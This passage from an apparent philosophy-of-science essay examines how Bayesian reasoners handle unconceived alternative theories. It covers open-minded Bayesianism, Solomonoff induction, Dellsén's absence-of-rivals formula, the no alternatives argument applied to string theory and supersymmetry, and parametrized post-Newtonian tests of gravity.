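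In 2016 Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed shaving off into a set of rules that they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. They considered several versions, and the one they preferred works as follows:

1. Divide the prior probability between the formulated theories and the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the catch-all's share as an unspecified number, since they see no sensible way to choose one. In the example it is 0.2.
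2. When evidence comes in, apply Bayes' rule to the formulated theories alone, on the supposition that one of them is true. On that supposition, H1 and H2 have priors of 0.625 and 0.375, and the experiment changes these to 0.87 and 0.13.
3. When someone formulates a new theory, take its prior from the catch-all as if it had been on the list from the start. Then work out how probable the new theory makes the old evidence, and recalculate all the posteriors.

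Suppose someone now thinks of H3 and gives it a prior of 0.05, taken from the catch-all. Suppose also that the experimental result had a likelihood of 0.9 under H3.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior before H3 | Posterior after H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| H2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| H3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | not yet formulated | 0.09 |
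| Catch-all | 0.15 | unknown | unknown | set aside | set aside |

H1 and H2 both lose probability to H3, but H1 is still 6.7 times as probable as H2 because their priors and likelihoods have not changed.

If we drop the assumption that one of the formulated theories is true, the probability of H1 again depends on an unknown likelihood and lies between 0.61 and 0.79. Before anyone thought of H3, it lay between 0.61 and 0.87. The range is now narrower because H3, which makes definite predictions, has replaced a quarter of the catch-all.

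The third step allows old evidence to support a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests are positive. This favours the dirty kitchen by more than three million to one, but even in a dirty kitchen the probability of five infected dishes is only about 0.0003. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If all three hypotheses had equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen given the results. This illustrates Fitelson and Thomason's warning, since the low likelihoods under both original hypotheses were a reason to look for another.

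Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their rules usually tell us what to believe only if we suppose that the truth is among the current theories. In that respect their approach is no better than Salmon's, but it adds a consistent way to change the list of theories.

### A stream of theories made to fit

A good rule for adding theories shouldn't stop people from learning the truth once someone has proposed it. If an ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with the true hypothesis on the list and gives it a prior above zero, their predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Open-minded Bayesians have the same guarantee if the number of new hypotheses is limited, but Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) proved in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that they can lose it if new ones keep coming.

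Suppose a coin is fair and someone has already proposed that it is, with a prior of 0.5. After 20 tosses, someone else proposes that the exact sequence of heads and tails was bound to happen, and that the next toss has a 75% chance of being heads. The new hypothesis is absurd, but it gives the old evidence a likelihood of 1, while the fair coin gives it a likelihood of about 1 in a million. A reasoner who assigns the new hypothesis a prior of only 0.0001 will therefore consider it about 200 times as probable as the true one, and will expect heads.

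Later tosses will count against the absurd hypothesis, because it wasn't made to fit them. But someone can then propose another hypothesis that fits the longer sequence, and so on forever. The reserve doesn't prevent this, because each new hypothesis could receive half the prior of the one before, and the reserve would never run out. In the simplest case, the proposer would only have to wait about one toss longer each time for the better fit to make up for the lower prior. The reasoner's predictions would never settle at 50%, even though the true hypothesis had been on the list almost from the start.

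Earman worried that new theories would get too little probability, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that they can get too much. To prevent this, they give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that came in before anyone proposed it. The hypothesis still takes its prior from a limited reserve, but the reasoner sets its likelihood on the old evidence to the probability they gave that evidence at the time. Its posterior therefore starts equal to its prior and rises only if it predicts later evidence well. In the running example, H3 would start at 0.06 among the formulated theories instead of 0.09.

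With this change, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the reasoner's predictions of the next outcome will, with probability 1, converge on the true probabilities. They conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the more distant future.

The repair suits coin tossing but is too strict for much of science. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. Under the repaired rule, this success would have given the theory no support, even though Einstein had not built the theory around the irregularity. Sterkenburg and de Heide also acknowledge that real investigators usually look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly. Their proof shows that the original rules can fail if people accept every proposal, so scientists seem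 to need a way to distinguish a theory that explains old evidence from one that merely repeats it.

### When thinking of something new changes the old comparisons

*Awareness growth* here means a change of belief that comes from thinking of a new possibility, not from new evidence. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule for it, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. Just as Bayes' rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities when evidence rules others out, reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the existing possibilities when someone adds new ones. Open-minded Bayesianism follows this rule, which is why H1 stayed 6.7 times as probable as H2 when H3 appeared.

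Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new possibility can make people reconsider the old ones. For example, Larry, the physicist with the noisy measuring device, thinks that the magnetic field and a vibrating component are equally probable causes. Then it occurs to him that the builders drilling next door may have damaged the power supply. He has heard the drilling all week without connecting it with the device's noise. But drilling would also shake the device, so he now thinks vibration is a more probable cause than the magnetic field. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses has changed, although he has no new evidence.

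A defender of the rule could say that adding the power supply to the list left Larry's ratio unchanged, and that the ratio changed only because he also noticed that the drilling was relevant. That description is reasonable, but it makes the rule less useful, because scientists often add a theory and reassess the evidence at the same time. The 6.7 in the example is secure only if H3 gives no reason to reconsider how plausible H1 and H2 are or what they predict. It seems best to keep the old ratios by default but expect exceptions, particularly when the new theory comes with a new way of looking at the evidence.

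### A defence of the ordinary rules

Many philosophers think that awareness growth forces us to give up orthodox Bayesianism, in which a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change only in response to evidence. They argue that an orthodox Bayesian can represent a new theory only if she has already given the catch-all a probability, and that no such probability would be reasonable. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the orthodox position by denying that the catch-all is special.

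Her example is a person who receives a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. The person can still think the book may be neither. If they know that the friend who gave it to them loves experimental literature, they may even have good reason to think "neither" is the most probable option. Someone can therefore have evidence about a catch-all without knowing what falls under it. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned are in a similar position. Conversely, a person who knows exactly what novels and poems are may have no idea which the parcel is more likely to contain.

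De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls whether or not anyone's awareness ever grows. If someone has degrees of belief that a book is a novel and that it is a poem, and their beliefs obey the laws of probability, they must also have a degree of belief that it is neither. When they first hear of short stories, "neither" divides into short stories and everything else, much as "poems" might divide into poems in verse and prose poems. De Canson thinks awareness always grows this way, by people drawing finer distinctions among possibilities they had already allowed for.

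This is a convincing answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable prior. The historical record, the quality of a field's methods and perhaps the failure of a long search for rivals can all be evidence about the probability that the true theory is missing. It is a weaker answer to the problem about likelihoods. Knowing a friend's taste helps us guess whether the book is something other than a novel or poems, but it helps much less with guessing how many pages such a book would have. Similarly, a physicist may think that the true theory of gravity is probably missing and have no idea what that theory implies about the next experiment. De Canson suggests that a range of probabilities might be worth exploring. The example shows how one could work, since H1 has a posterior between 0.61 and 0.87, and a single figure requires a value for c.

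Suppose the scientists had settled on 0.5 for c, which puts H1 at 0.71. If they then think of H3, with its likelihood of 0.9, and don't change their minds about c, the rest of the catch-all must have an average likelihood of about 0.37, and H1 stays at 0.71. So on the orthodox view, merely thinking of a good rival would not reduce anyone's confidence in H1. This may seem odd, because scientists do lose confidence when a good rival appears, and often they should.

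They can explain this by saying they learned from H3 that their value for c was too low. If the rest of the catch-all still seems to have an average likelihood of 0.5, c should have been 0.6, and the probability of H1 should have been 0.69. The loss of confidence then corrects an earlier mistake, and it will be small for people who were suitably cautious to begin with. Larry, who had given the catch-all no probability, lost much more.

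### Putting every computable hypothesis on the list

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed in 1964 a system that does without a catch-all altogether. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain and defend it. The list contains every hypothesis whose predictions a computer program could work out, including all those that no one has thought of. Each hypothesis H has the prior

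P(H) = 2^(−K(H))

where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's predictions. Every extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that needs a program ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of its prior. Simple hypotheses start out more probable, but none has a prior of zero.

In theory this fills both gaps in the running example. The 0.2 in reserve becomes the combined prior of all the computable hypotheses that nobody has formulated, and c becomes the weighted average of their likelihoods. A newly formulated theory already had a prior that depended only on its complexity, so nobody has to decide how much prior it should take from the reserve.

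The system also penalizes hypotheses made to fit the data. Someone who claims that a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses was bound to happen must put the sequence into the program. If the sequence has no simple pattern, this takes about 20 extra bits and divides the prior by about a million, which roughly cancels the hypothesis's millionfold advantage in likelihood over the fair coin. A theory that explains old evidence without building it in avoids this penalty, so Mercury's orbit could count fully in favour of general relativity. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of the Earth-centred astronomy of the ancient Greeks, in which each circle added to the planets' orbits improved the fit with observations but also lengthened the program.

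If the process that produces the data is computable, the predictions of Solomonoff's system converge on the true probabilities, and its total expected error is at most proportional to the complexity of that process. Rathmanner and Hutter think that the laws of physics, as far as we know them, are computable. They argue that even if the true process is not computable, Solomonoff's system will predict well wherever some computable method does.

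Nobody can carry out the calculation. To find K for a hypothesis, we would have to know that no shorter program makes the same predictions. We could run all the shorter programs, but some would still be running whenever we stopped, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them would eventually finish. The sum over all hypotheses, which gives the overall probability of the data, has a similar problem. We can estimate it by running more programs for longer, and the estimate rises towards the right value, but we never know how close it is.

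Hilary Putnam explained in 1963 why a cleverer method could not avoid the difficulty. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which each digit is the one the method gives the lower probability (or 0 if it gives both the same probability). The sequence is computable because the method is. But the method never learns to predict it, because it never gives the digit that comes next a probability above one half. So no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence.

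Another limitation of the system is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes every K by no more than a fixed amount, which makes little difference with enough data. But with little data it can matter a lot, since a change of even ten bits alters the ratio between two priors by a factor of about a thousand. In that case, the choice of language may be about as arbitrary as the choice of 0.2 for the catch-all.

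Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff's system to perfect play in chess, which nobody can compute in practice but which chess programs approximate well enough to beat world champions. Useful approximations of Solomonoff's system also exist. Context tree weighting, for example, efficiently combines the predictions of an enormous number of hypotheses about how the next symbol in a sequence depends on the last few. But every approximation covers only some of the computable hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter don't see this as a problem, because anyone who later thinks of a missing hypothesis can give it the prior it would always have had. This does remove one arbitrary choice, but until then the missing hypothesis contributes nothing to P(E), and the included hypotheses may look more probable than they are.

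## When failure to find a rival counts as evidence

If many scientists spend a long time looking for a rival to a theory and find none, that seems to be a reason to think that few or none exist. How strong a reason it is depends on how likely the search was to find a rival if one existed.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, thinks the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is half right. Never having seen a pink elephant makes it more probable that there are none, since people would be more likely to have seen one if there were any. But it isn't enough to make anyone confident, unless they had a good chance of seeing one or already had reason to think that elephants are never pink.

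### Dellsén's formula

Take a class of successful theories and ask how many have a serious rival that present evidence supports equally well. Let *a* be the proportion that have no such rival. Let *s* be the proportion of the others for which someone has found one. (Dellsén calls these "plausibility" and "sensitivity".) Nobody can find a rival that doesn't exist, so the probability of finding none when there is none is 1. Bayes' rule then gives

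P(no rival exists | none found) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − s))

and dividing top and bottom by *a* gives Dellsén's version:

P(no rival exists | none found) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/a − 1))

In Dellsén's example, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.9. Of 1,000 theories, 200 have no equally supported rival and 800 have one. Scientists find rivals for 720 of the 800 and miss the other 80. So 280 theories have no known rival, and 200 of them, or 71%, really have none. If *s* were only 0.3, scientists would miss the rivals of 560 theories, and the figure would drop to 200 out of 760, or 26%.

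Even someone who thinks that most successful theories have equally supported rivals can therefore trust a theory that has survived a good enough search. If *a* is 0.2, a theory that survives the search is more likely than not to have no such rival when *s* is above 0.75.

### Judging how good a search has been

Nobody can measure *s* directly, because that would require counting the undiscovered rivals. Dellsén suggests judging it from four factors. The *domain* matters because some subjects, such as subatomic physics, call for ideas very unlike everyday ones. *Openness* is scientists' willingness to consider other approaches. The *community* should be large and well trained. The more *time* people have spent working with a theory, the more chances they have had to come across a rival.

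Dellsén uses these indicators against Stanford's new induction. Fresnel proposed his theory of light in 1818, and Dellsén dates Maxwell's rival theory to 1855. Physicists have had the photon theory since 1905, and they are now far more numerous and better trained. Biologists considered and rejected the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann within about three decades, when the study of heredity was barely a profession (Britain's genetics society dates from 1919). Mendelian genetics has lasted more than a century in a much larger field. Dellsén finds no clear difference in domain or openness in either case. If today's theories have survived better searches for rivals, earlier scientists' failures to find rivals are weaker evidence about today's theories.

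This is a good reply to anyone who treats all successful theories alike, but it is hard to say how much difference it makes, because people tend to find the easier rivals first. A rival to the photon theory, if there is one, may be much harder to think of than Maxwell's rival to Fresnel's theory was, so a larger community might have no better chance of finding it.

Newton's mechanics, which did well on the community and time indicators, is again a difficult case. Dellsén replies that high sensitivity is no guarantee, and that such cases are rare among theories that do well on all four indicators. But before the twentieth century, few theories had been through a long search by a large community, so the rarity of such cases is weak evidence that the indicators work.

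A theory with no equally supported rival may still be improbable, because many slightly less supported theories could together have most of the probability, like the other horses in van Fraassen's race. Dellsén doesn't claim otherwise. He is answering an argument against realism, and he leaves the positive case for each theory to rest on the evidence for that theory.

### The no alternatives argument

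Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a failed search for rivals can raise the probability of the theory itself. They are interested in sciences where evidence is scarce. One example is string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces, including gravity, in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings. Experiments that could test it directly would need energies many orders of magnitude beyond today's. Its supporters often say that nobody has found another theory that does the same job. String theory could not predict an observation of this kind, so Dawid and colleagues call it *non-empirical* evidence.

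Their model has four variables:

- Y is the number of alternatives to the theory. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, given how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.
- F is the result of the search, namely that scientists have not found an alternative.
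- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate (right about everything observable).

Theories that make the same predictions count as one theory, and so do versions that differ only in a detail such as a particle's mass. Without these rules, anyone could produce endless alternatives by changing a number.

The argument needs five assumptions:

1. The failed search is relevant to T only because of what it indicates about the number of alternatives.
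2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that might be the right one, the smaller number makes both T and a failed search more likely than the larger one does.

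Dawid and colleagues prove from these assumptions that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory in the Bayesian sense. They compare every pair of possible numbers of rivals. In each pair, the smaller number makes both T and a failed search at least as probable as the larger number does, and in at least one pair it makes both strictly more probable. T and F are therefore positively correlated.

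A sceptic might object that every theory has infinitely many alternatives. Dawid and colleagues answer by allowing Y to be infinite, and assuming that an infinite Y makes neither T nor a failed search more probable than any finite value does. The proof still works unless the sceptic is certain that Y is infinite, since no evidence can change a probability of 1.

They also prove that evidence can lower the expected number of alternatives from infinity to a finite number but can never raise it from a finite number to infinity. They think this fits scientists' tendency to converge on theories more often than they diverge. That seems to read too much into the result, because evidence could still raise the expected number from two to two million.

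### A small example

Suppose there are either no alternatives, with a probability of 0.2, or infinitely many. The theory has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are infinitely many. The problem of finding an alternative is equally likely to be manageable or too hard for present scientists. If there are no alternatives, the search is certain to fail. If there are infinitely many, it has a 20% chance of failing when the problem is manageable and a 90% chance when it is too hard. The overall probability of failure is then

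P(F) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.64

and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| There are no alternatives | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| The theory is adequate | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| The problem is too hard | 0.50 | 0.72 |

(Dellsén's formula also gives 0.31, with *a* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.45.)

The failed search confirms the theory, but it more strongly confirms that the problem is too hard. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a significant argument has to show that the search supports the theory more than it supports the scientists' inability to find a rival, and that this is hard to prove in general. If everyone knew that the problem was manageable, the same failure would raise the theory's probability from 0.26 to 0.54. If there were a 90% chance that it was too hard, the probability would rise only to 0.29.

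### Whether the number of rivals matters

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, thinks the proof begs the question against empiricists. The fourth and fifth assumptions make a theory's probability depend on how many other theories could fit the data. The theory makes no predictions about that number, so an empiricist will want to know why it is relevant. Scientists don't pick theories at random, and there is no obvious reason to give a theory they have worked out the same chance as one they know nothing about. One could argue that scientists are more likely to have chosen the right theory when there are fewer to choose from, but van Basshuysen replies that treating their choice as a sign of truth already appeals to non-empirical evidence.

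This is right about an empiricist who accepts only empirical evidence. But few people who worry about unconceived alternatives can take that position, because they think unknown rivals are a reason for less confidence in a theory. If so, evidence that there are few such rivals should be a reason for more confidence. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, makes the related point that anyone who trusts a well-tested theory's next prediction already assumes that few other theories fit the same data and predict something else.

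Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1, and the first five imply a background theory, which therefore has a probability of 0.5. Scientists then rule out one of those five, and the background theory's probability falls to about 0.44. Van Basshuysen argues that this drop should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply the theory, lowering each to just under 0.1. They would then be less probable even though there were fewer alternatives.

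The counterexample seems to count the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule raises the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 1/9, or about 0.11, and the fall in the background theory's probability follows from that change. When van Basshuysen uses this fall as further evidence, the nine final probabilities add up to about 1.01.

A better reason to doubt the fourth assumption is that the theoretical constraints scientists currently accept, which any alternative has to satisfy, might be wrong. If they are too strict, they could exclude the right theory along with most of the others, so that few alternatives remain even though the accepted theory is false. Requiring light to be purely a wave, for instance, would have excluded Einstein's quanta. A small number of alternatives therefore supports a theory only if scientists have good reason to trust the constraints.

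The second assumption matters less. Herzberg (2014), in *A Note on "The No Alternatives Argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need difficulty and the number of alternatives to be independent. One might expect them to be dependent, since problems with few solutions may be harder.

### How much a failed search can show

The theorem guarantees only that the theory's probability goes up, and the increase could be tiny. Suppose someone in the example above had given "no alternatives" a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.2. The failed search would then raise the theory's probability from 10.08% to 10.15%. Menon (2018) makes this the main objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*. Non-empirical evidence is useful where experiments are lacking only if it makes more than a negligible difference, and the formal argument can't guarantee that it will. Menon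 thinks the difference is significant only if someone adjusts the priors in an implausible way to get that result.

Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful field of research. Much of the support then comes from the field's record rather than from the failed search. Dawid had already said that the no alternatives argument isn't significant by itself and needs support from at least one of two other arguments.

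The *meta-inductive argument* uses the track record of similar theories. If theories of a similar kind, chosen in a similar way, have usually passed their tests once scientists could run them, they probably had few alternatives, since otherwise scientists would have been lucky to find the right ones so often. A new theory of the same kind probably has few alternatives too. This helps with the main weakness of the no alternatives argument, which is that scientists may not have been clever enough to find the alternatives. Scientists with that limitation would not have such a good record of successful predictions.

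Suppose a good record raises the prior for "no alternatives" in the example from 0.2 to 0.6. The theory's probability is then 0.58 before the search and 0.69 after it fails. Most of the increase from the original 0.26 therefore comes from the record, so anyone who doubts that the new theory belongs with the earlier successes should also doubt most of the increase.

The other supporting argument is from *unexpected explanatory connections*. Scientists sometimes find that a theory they devised to solve one problem also solves several others. Dawid reasons that if there are many problems and only a few possible theories, each theory will have to solve many problems on average, so a theory that solves more problems than it was designed for is a sign that there are few possible theories. But the problems might be connected for some deeper reason unrelated to this theory, in which case a rival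 could solve them all just as well.

Dawid doesn't extend this treatment to everything that makes physicists like a theory, such as beauty or a strong gut feeling, because there is no agreed way to measure either and no observation links them to success. He counts a theory as successful if it is *viable*, meaning that it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as below a certain energy. A viable theory could still be false about what lies behind the data, so even a very strong argument of this kind wouldn't help settle the dispute between realists and instrumentalists.

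### The Higgs mechanism and string theory

The best example of a successful no alternatives argument is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were convinced that no other kind of theory could account for their data. They expected to find some sign of the mechanism at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and in 2012 experimenters there found a Higgs boson. The physicists had trusted only the general principle, leaving open, for instance, how many Higgs particles there were and whether these had parts.

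One success doesn't show how often such arguments succeed. Maxwell's argument for a medium and Weismann's for dividing up the germ-plasm were in effect no-alternatives arguments too, and both reached the wrong conclusion. It would help to list occasions when most of a field thought there was no alternative, chosen without regard to how things turned out. Dawid would presumably want to restrict the list to modern particle physics, where the record is better, but that would leave fewer cases to judge from.

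String theory is a harder case. Its supporters can appeal to all three arguments, because they have found no other theory that unifies all the forces, string theory has turned out to explain things nobody designed it to explain, and it continues a line of research that led to the very successful standard model of particle physics. Dawid admits that the last argument is tricky. String theory is much more difficult than the standard model and nobody fully understands it, so physicists may be worse at judging what the alternatives are. He thinks the unexpected explanations help, because physicists could hardly have found them without understanding the subject fairly well.

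Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that depending too heavily on such evidence makes science less reliable, and that string theory illustrates the danger. Rovelli is a founder of loop quantum gravity, a different approach to combining gravity with quantum mechanics, so the claim that there are no alternatives is in dispute. String theorists can answer that loop quantum gravity doesn't attempt to unify all the forces. But then the lack of alternatives supports string theory only for people who already think the right theory must unify them.

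Part of the quarrel is over the word "confirmed", which physicists often use to mean established beyond reasonable doubt and Bayesian philosophers use for any increase in probability. Dawid says that non-empirical evidence has never been conclusive in any science, and compares it to testimony. We can reasonably rely on what people say they have seen if they have been reliable before, but the best check is still to look for ourselves.

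Some theories, such as *superdeterminism*, have much less claim to this kind of support than string theory. Superdeterminism is the proposal that the choice of what to measure in a quantum experiment is not independent of the properties of the particles measured. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers whether a no alternatives argument could support it as a fundamental theory, and finds that it is far from the only candidate. Unlike string theorists, supporters of superdeterminism haven't yet shown what their theory would achieve or how it compares with other programmes.

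A no alternatives argument can also undermine itself. If physicists become so convinced by it that they stop looking for rivals, *s* falls, and the continued absence of rivals stops being good evidence. Dawid therefore argues in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020) that taking such evidence seriously is a reason to pursue other research programmes, not suppress them. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) emphasizes this more, arguing that scientists need to develop more rival theories when tests are scarce, because competition between theories then has to partly take the place of experiments.

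### Supersymmetry

Many physicists were also confident that the LHC would find evidence of supersymmetry, and so far their confidence looks much less justified. If nature is supersymmetric, every known kind of particle has a partner with a different spin. *Low-energy* supersymmetry is roughly the hypothesis that at least some of these partners are light enough for present or foreseeable colliders to produce. By 2024 the LHC had found no such partners.

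Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, ask whether the earlier confidence was reasonable and how far it should have fallen. An important part of the case for supersymmetry concerns the strengths of three fundamental forces, which change with energy. If supersymmetric partners exist, these strengths become almost equal at a very high energy. One would expect this if the three are aspects of a single force, as *grand unified theories* propose. Dawid and Wells put the probability of this near-equality at about 1 in 1,000 if the forces are not unified.

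It would be easy to conclude that the evidence favours a supersymmetric grand unified theory by 1,000 to one, but there might be some other explanation that nobody has thought of. Dawid and Wells have a moderate physicist give this a probability of 2.5%. The probability of the coincidence without unification then becomes

0.975 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.026

and the evidence favours unification by a little under 40 to one. Making the coincidence more extreme would hardly change this, because nearly all of the 0.026 comes from the unconceived explanation. Dawid and Wells conclude that it matters little whether a coincidence is one in ten thousand or one in ten million billion.

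They apply the same method to several pieces of evidence, with physicists of different temperaments:

| | Probability of an unconceived explanation | Supersymmetry before the LHC | Supersymmetry after the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 82% | 61% |
| Moderate | 2.5% | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 22% | 19% |

The first column applies to most of the evidence. The optimist and the moderate start with the same 10% prior for supersymmetry, and the pessimist starts with 5%. They also differ over *naturalness*, the idea that a theory shouldn't depend on very large numbers happening to cancel almost exactly. Many physicists had expected supersymmetry to explain naturally why the masses of particles such as the Higgs boson are so far below the energies at which gravity becomes strong. The versions that fit the LHC's results don't explain this, so naturalness no longer supports supersymmetry,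 and the optimist, who had relied on it most, loses the most confidence. The confidence of a skeptic about naturalness who otherwise agrees with the moderate falls only from 63% to 54%.

On whether naturalness itself could have non-empirical support, *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that the past successes of naturalness support only a form of it that was already well grounded, not the form in dispute.

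Confidence falls less than one might expect after such a long search, partly because the Higgs boson turned out to be light, which supersymmetry predicts and the standard model alone does not. Dawid and Wells also assign a probability of 0.5 to finding no partners even if low-energy supersymmetry is correct, because in some versions many of the partners are too heavy for the LHC. If that probability were 0.1, the moderate would end at about 19% instead of 54%.

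The probabilities for unconceived explanations also seem low. Dawid and Wells base them on how often promising but untested theories succeed, and think a view much more pessimistic than their pessimist's would be hard to defend. Stanford would surely disagree. For someone who thought there was an even chance that the coincidence had an unconceived explanation, it would favour unification by only two to one.

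Their model also treats the unconceived explanations as independent. The known particles of matter fit the patterns that a grand unified theory requires. Dawid and Wells give this fit a probability of about 3% without unification. With the moderate's numbers, the fit and the meeting of the three forces together favour a supersymmetric grand unified theory by roughly 700 to one, because accounting for both would take two separate unknown explanations, each with a probability of 2.5%. But a good unconceived theory might well explain both at once, as grand unified theories do. If a single unknown theory with a probability of 2.5% explained both, the two coincidences together would favour unification by only about 40 to one, hardly more than the meeting of the forces does alone.

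## Surveying possible theories systematically

Dawid and Wells had to guess the probability that an unknown theory explained the evidence for supersymmetry. Scientists can sometimes do better by working out what a whole family of theories would predict, including members that nobody has written down. Mayo's detective ruled out every suspect over six feet tall without needing to know their names. Physicists have done something similar with theories of gravity.

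### Ten numbers for gravity

General relativity belongs to a large family of *metric theories*, in which gravity acts on matter only through a metric, a rule that gives the distance and time between nearby events. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (Will 2014) lists three assumptions that all these theories share: spacetime has a metric, small falling bodies follow the straightest paths it allows, and inside a small, freely falling laboratory the rest of physics is the same as in special relativity. The theories differ in how matter produces the metric, and many include extra fields that help produce it.

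These disagreements could take endless forms, but few of them matter in the Solar System, where gravity is weak and the planets move slowly compared with light. There, nearly every metric theory predicts what Newton's theory does, plus small corrections. The corrections have the same mathematical form in all of these theories and differ only in size. The *parametrized post-Newtonian framework*, which Kenneth Nordtvedt and Clifford Will developed around 1970, represents those sizes with ten adjustable numbers.

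| Parameter | What it measures | Value in general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| γ | How much a given mass curves space | 1 |
| β | How far the gravity of several masses departs from a simple sum | 1 |
| ξ | Whether local gravity depends on where the laboratory is, for example in relation to the galaxy | 0 |
| α₁, α₂, α₃ | Whether local gravity depends on how fast the laboratory moves through the universe | 0 |
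| ζ₁, ζ₂, ζ₃, ζ₄ | Whether total momentum can change (α₃ measures this too) | 0 |

Physicists can measure these numbers without having a particular theory in mind. According to Will, the Sun bends a ray of light that just grazes it by an angle of

½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds

General relativity, with γ at 1, predicts the full 1.75 arcseconds of bending. A theory with γ at 0 predicts half as much, and one that Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 predicts none, which corresponds to a γ of −1. The Sun also delays signals that pass near it, by an amount that depends on γ. Radio signals to and from the Cassini spacecraft gave γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. If we allow twice the stated error, γ lies between 0.999975 and 1.000067, which rules out every metric theory that gives a value outside this range, including those nobody has thought of yet.

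Brans–Dicke theory, a well-known rival, has an extra field whose influence depends on a constant ω that the theory does not fix. Its value of γ is (1 + ω)/(2 + ω), so the Cassini result excludes every version with ω below about 40,000. *Classical tests of New General Relativity* (2026) considers another family of theories, which differ in a number k. These theories bend light 1 − (k − 2)/3 times as much as general relativity does, so k must be within about 0.0001 of 2, the value at which they match general relativity.

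A single measurement often restricts only a combination of parameters. The extra turning of Mercury's orbit, for instance, is (2 + 2γ − β)/3 times what general relativity predicts. A theory with γ at 1.1 and β at 1.2 would match Mercury's orbit exactly but predict 5% too much bending of light. The bound on β therefore depends on what one assumes about γ, and *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023) separates results that fit both parameters together from those that hold one fixed. One recent value is β − 1 = (−4.5 ± 5.6) × 10⁻⁵. Bounds on the other parameters vary widely in tightness. *Exploring Scalarized Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet Theories Through the Lens of Parametrized Post-Newtonian Formalism* (2025) lists limits of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for α₃ but only 2 × 10⁻² for ζ₁.

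The framework also suggests experiments. *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory* (Damour, 2025) explains that if 4β − γ − 3 were not zero, the rate at which a body falls would depend on how strongly its own gravity holds it together. The Earth and the Moon would then fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates. General relativity predicts no such difference, so someone who had considered only that theory would have had little reason to look for one. *Parameterized Post-Newtonian Analysis of Quadratic Gravity and Solar System Constraints* (2026) gives the measured value of 4β − γ − 3 as (0.6 ± 5.2) × 10⁻⁴. According to Damour, every gravitational experiment so far is compatible with general relativity.

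### Eliminating theories by the family

John Earman used this research in *Bayes or Bust?* as a model of eliminative induction. On his account, scientists explore the possible theories, classify them by what they would predict, and then run experiments that rule out whole classes at once. He held that scientists make progress if they rule out a large part of the possibilities, even if infinitely many remain.

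This method partly solves the problem of the catch-all's unknown likelihood, because the probability of a result under an unformulated *metric* theory depends only on a few numbers. Suppose that general relativity starts with a probability of 0.5, unknown metric theories whose γ is clearly different from 1 have 0.3, those whose γ is too close to 1 to distinguish have 0.1, and non-metric theories have the remaining 0.1. An experiment then finds that γ is 1 within its margin of error, a result that is almost certain if general relativity or one of the theories close to it is true.

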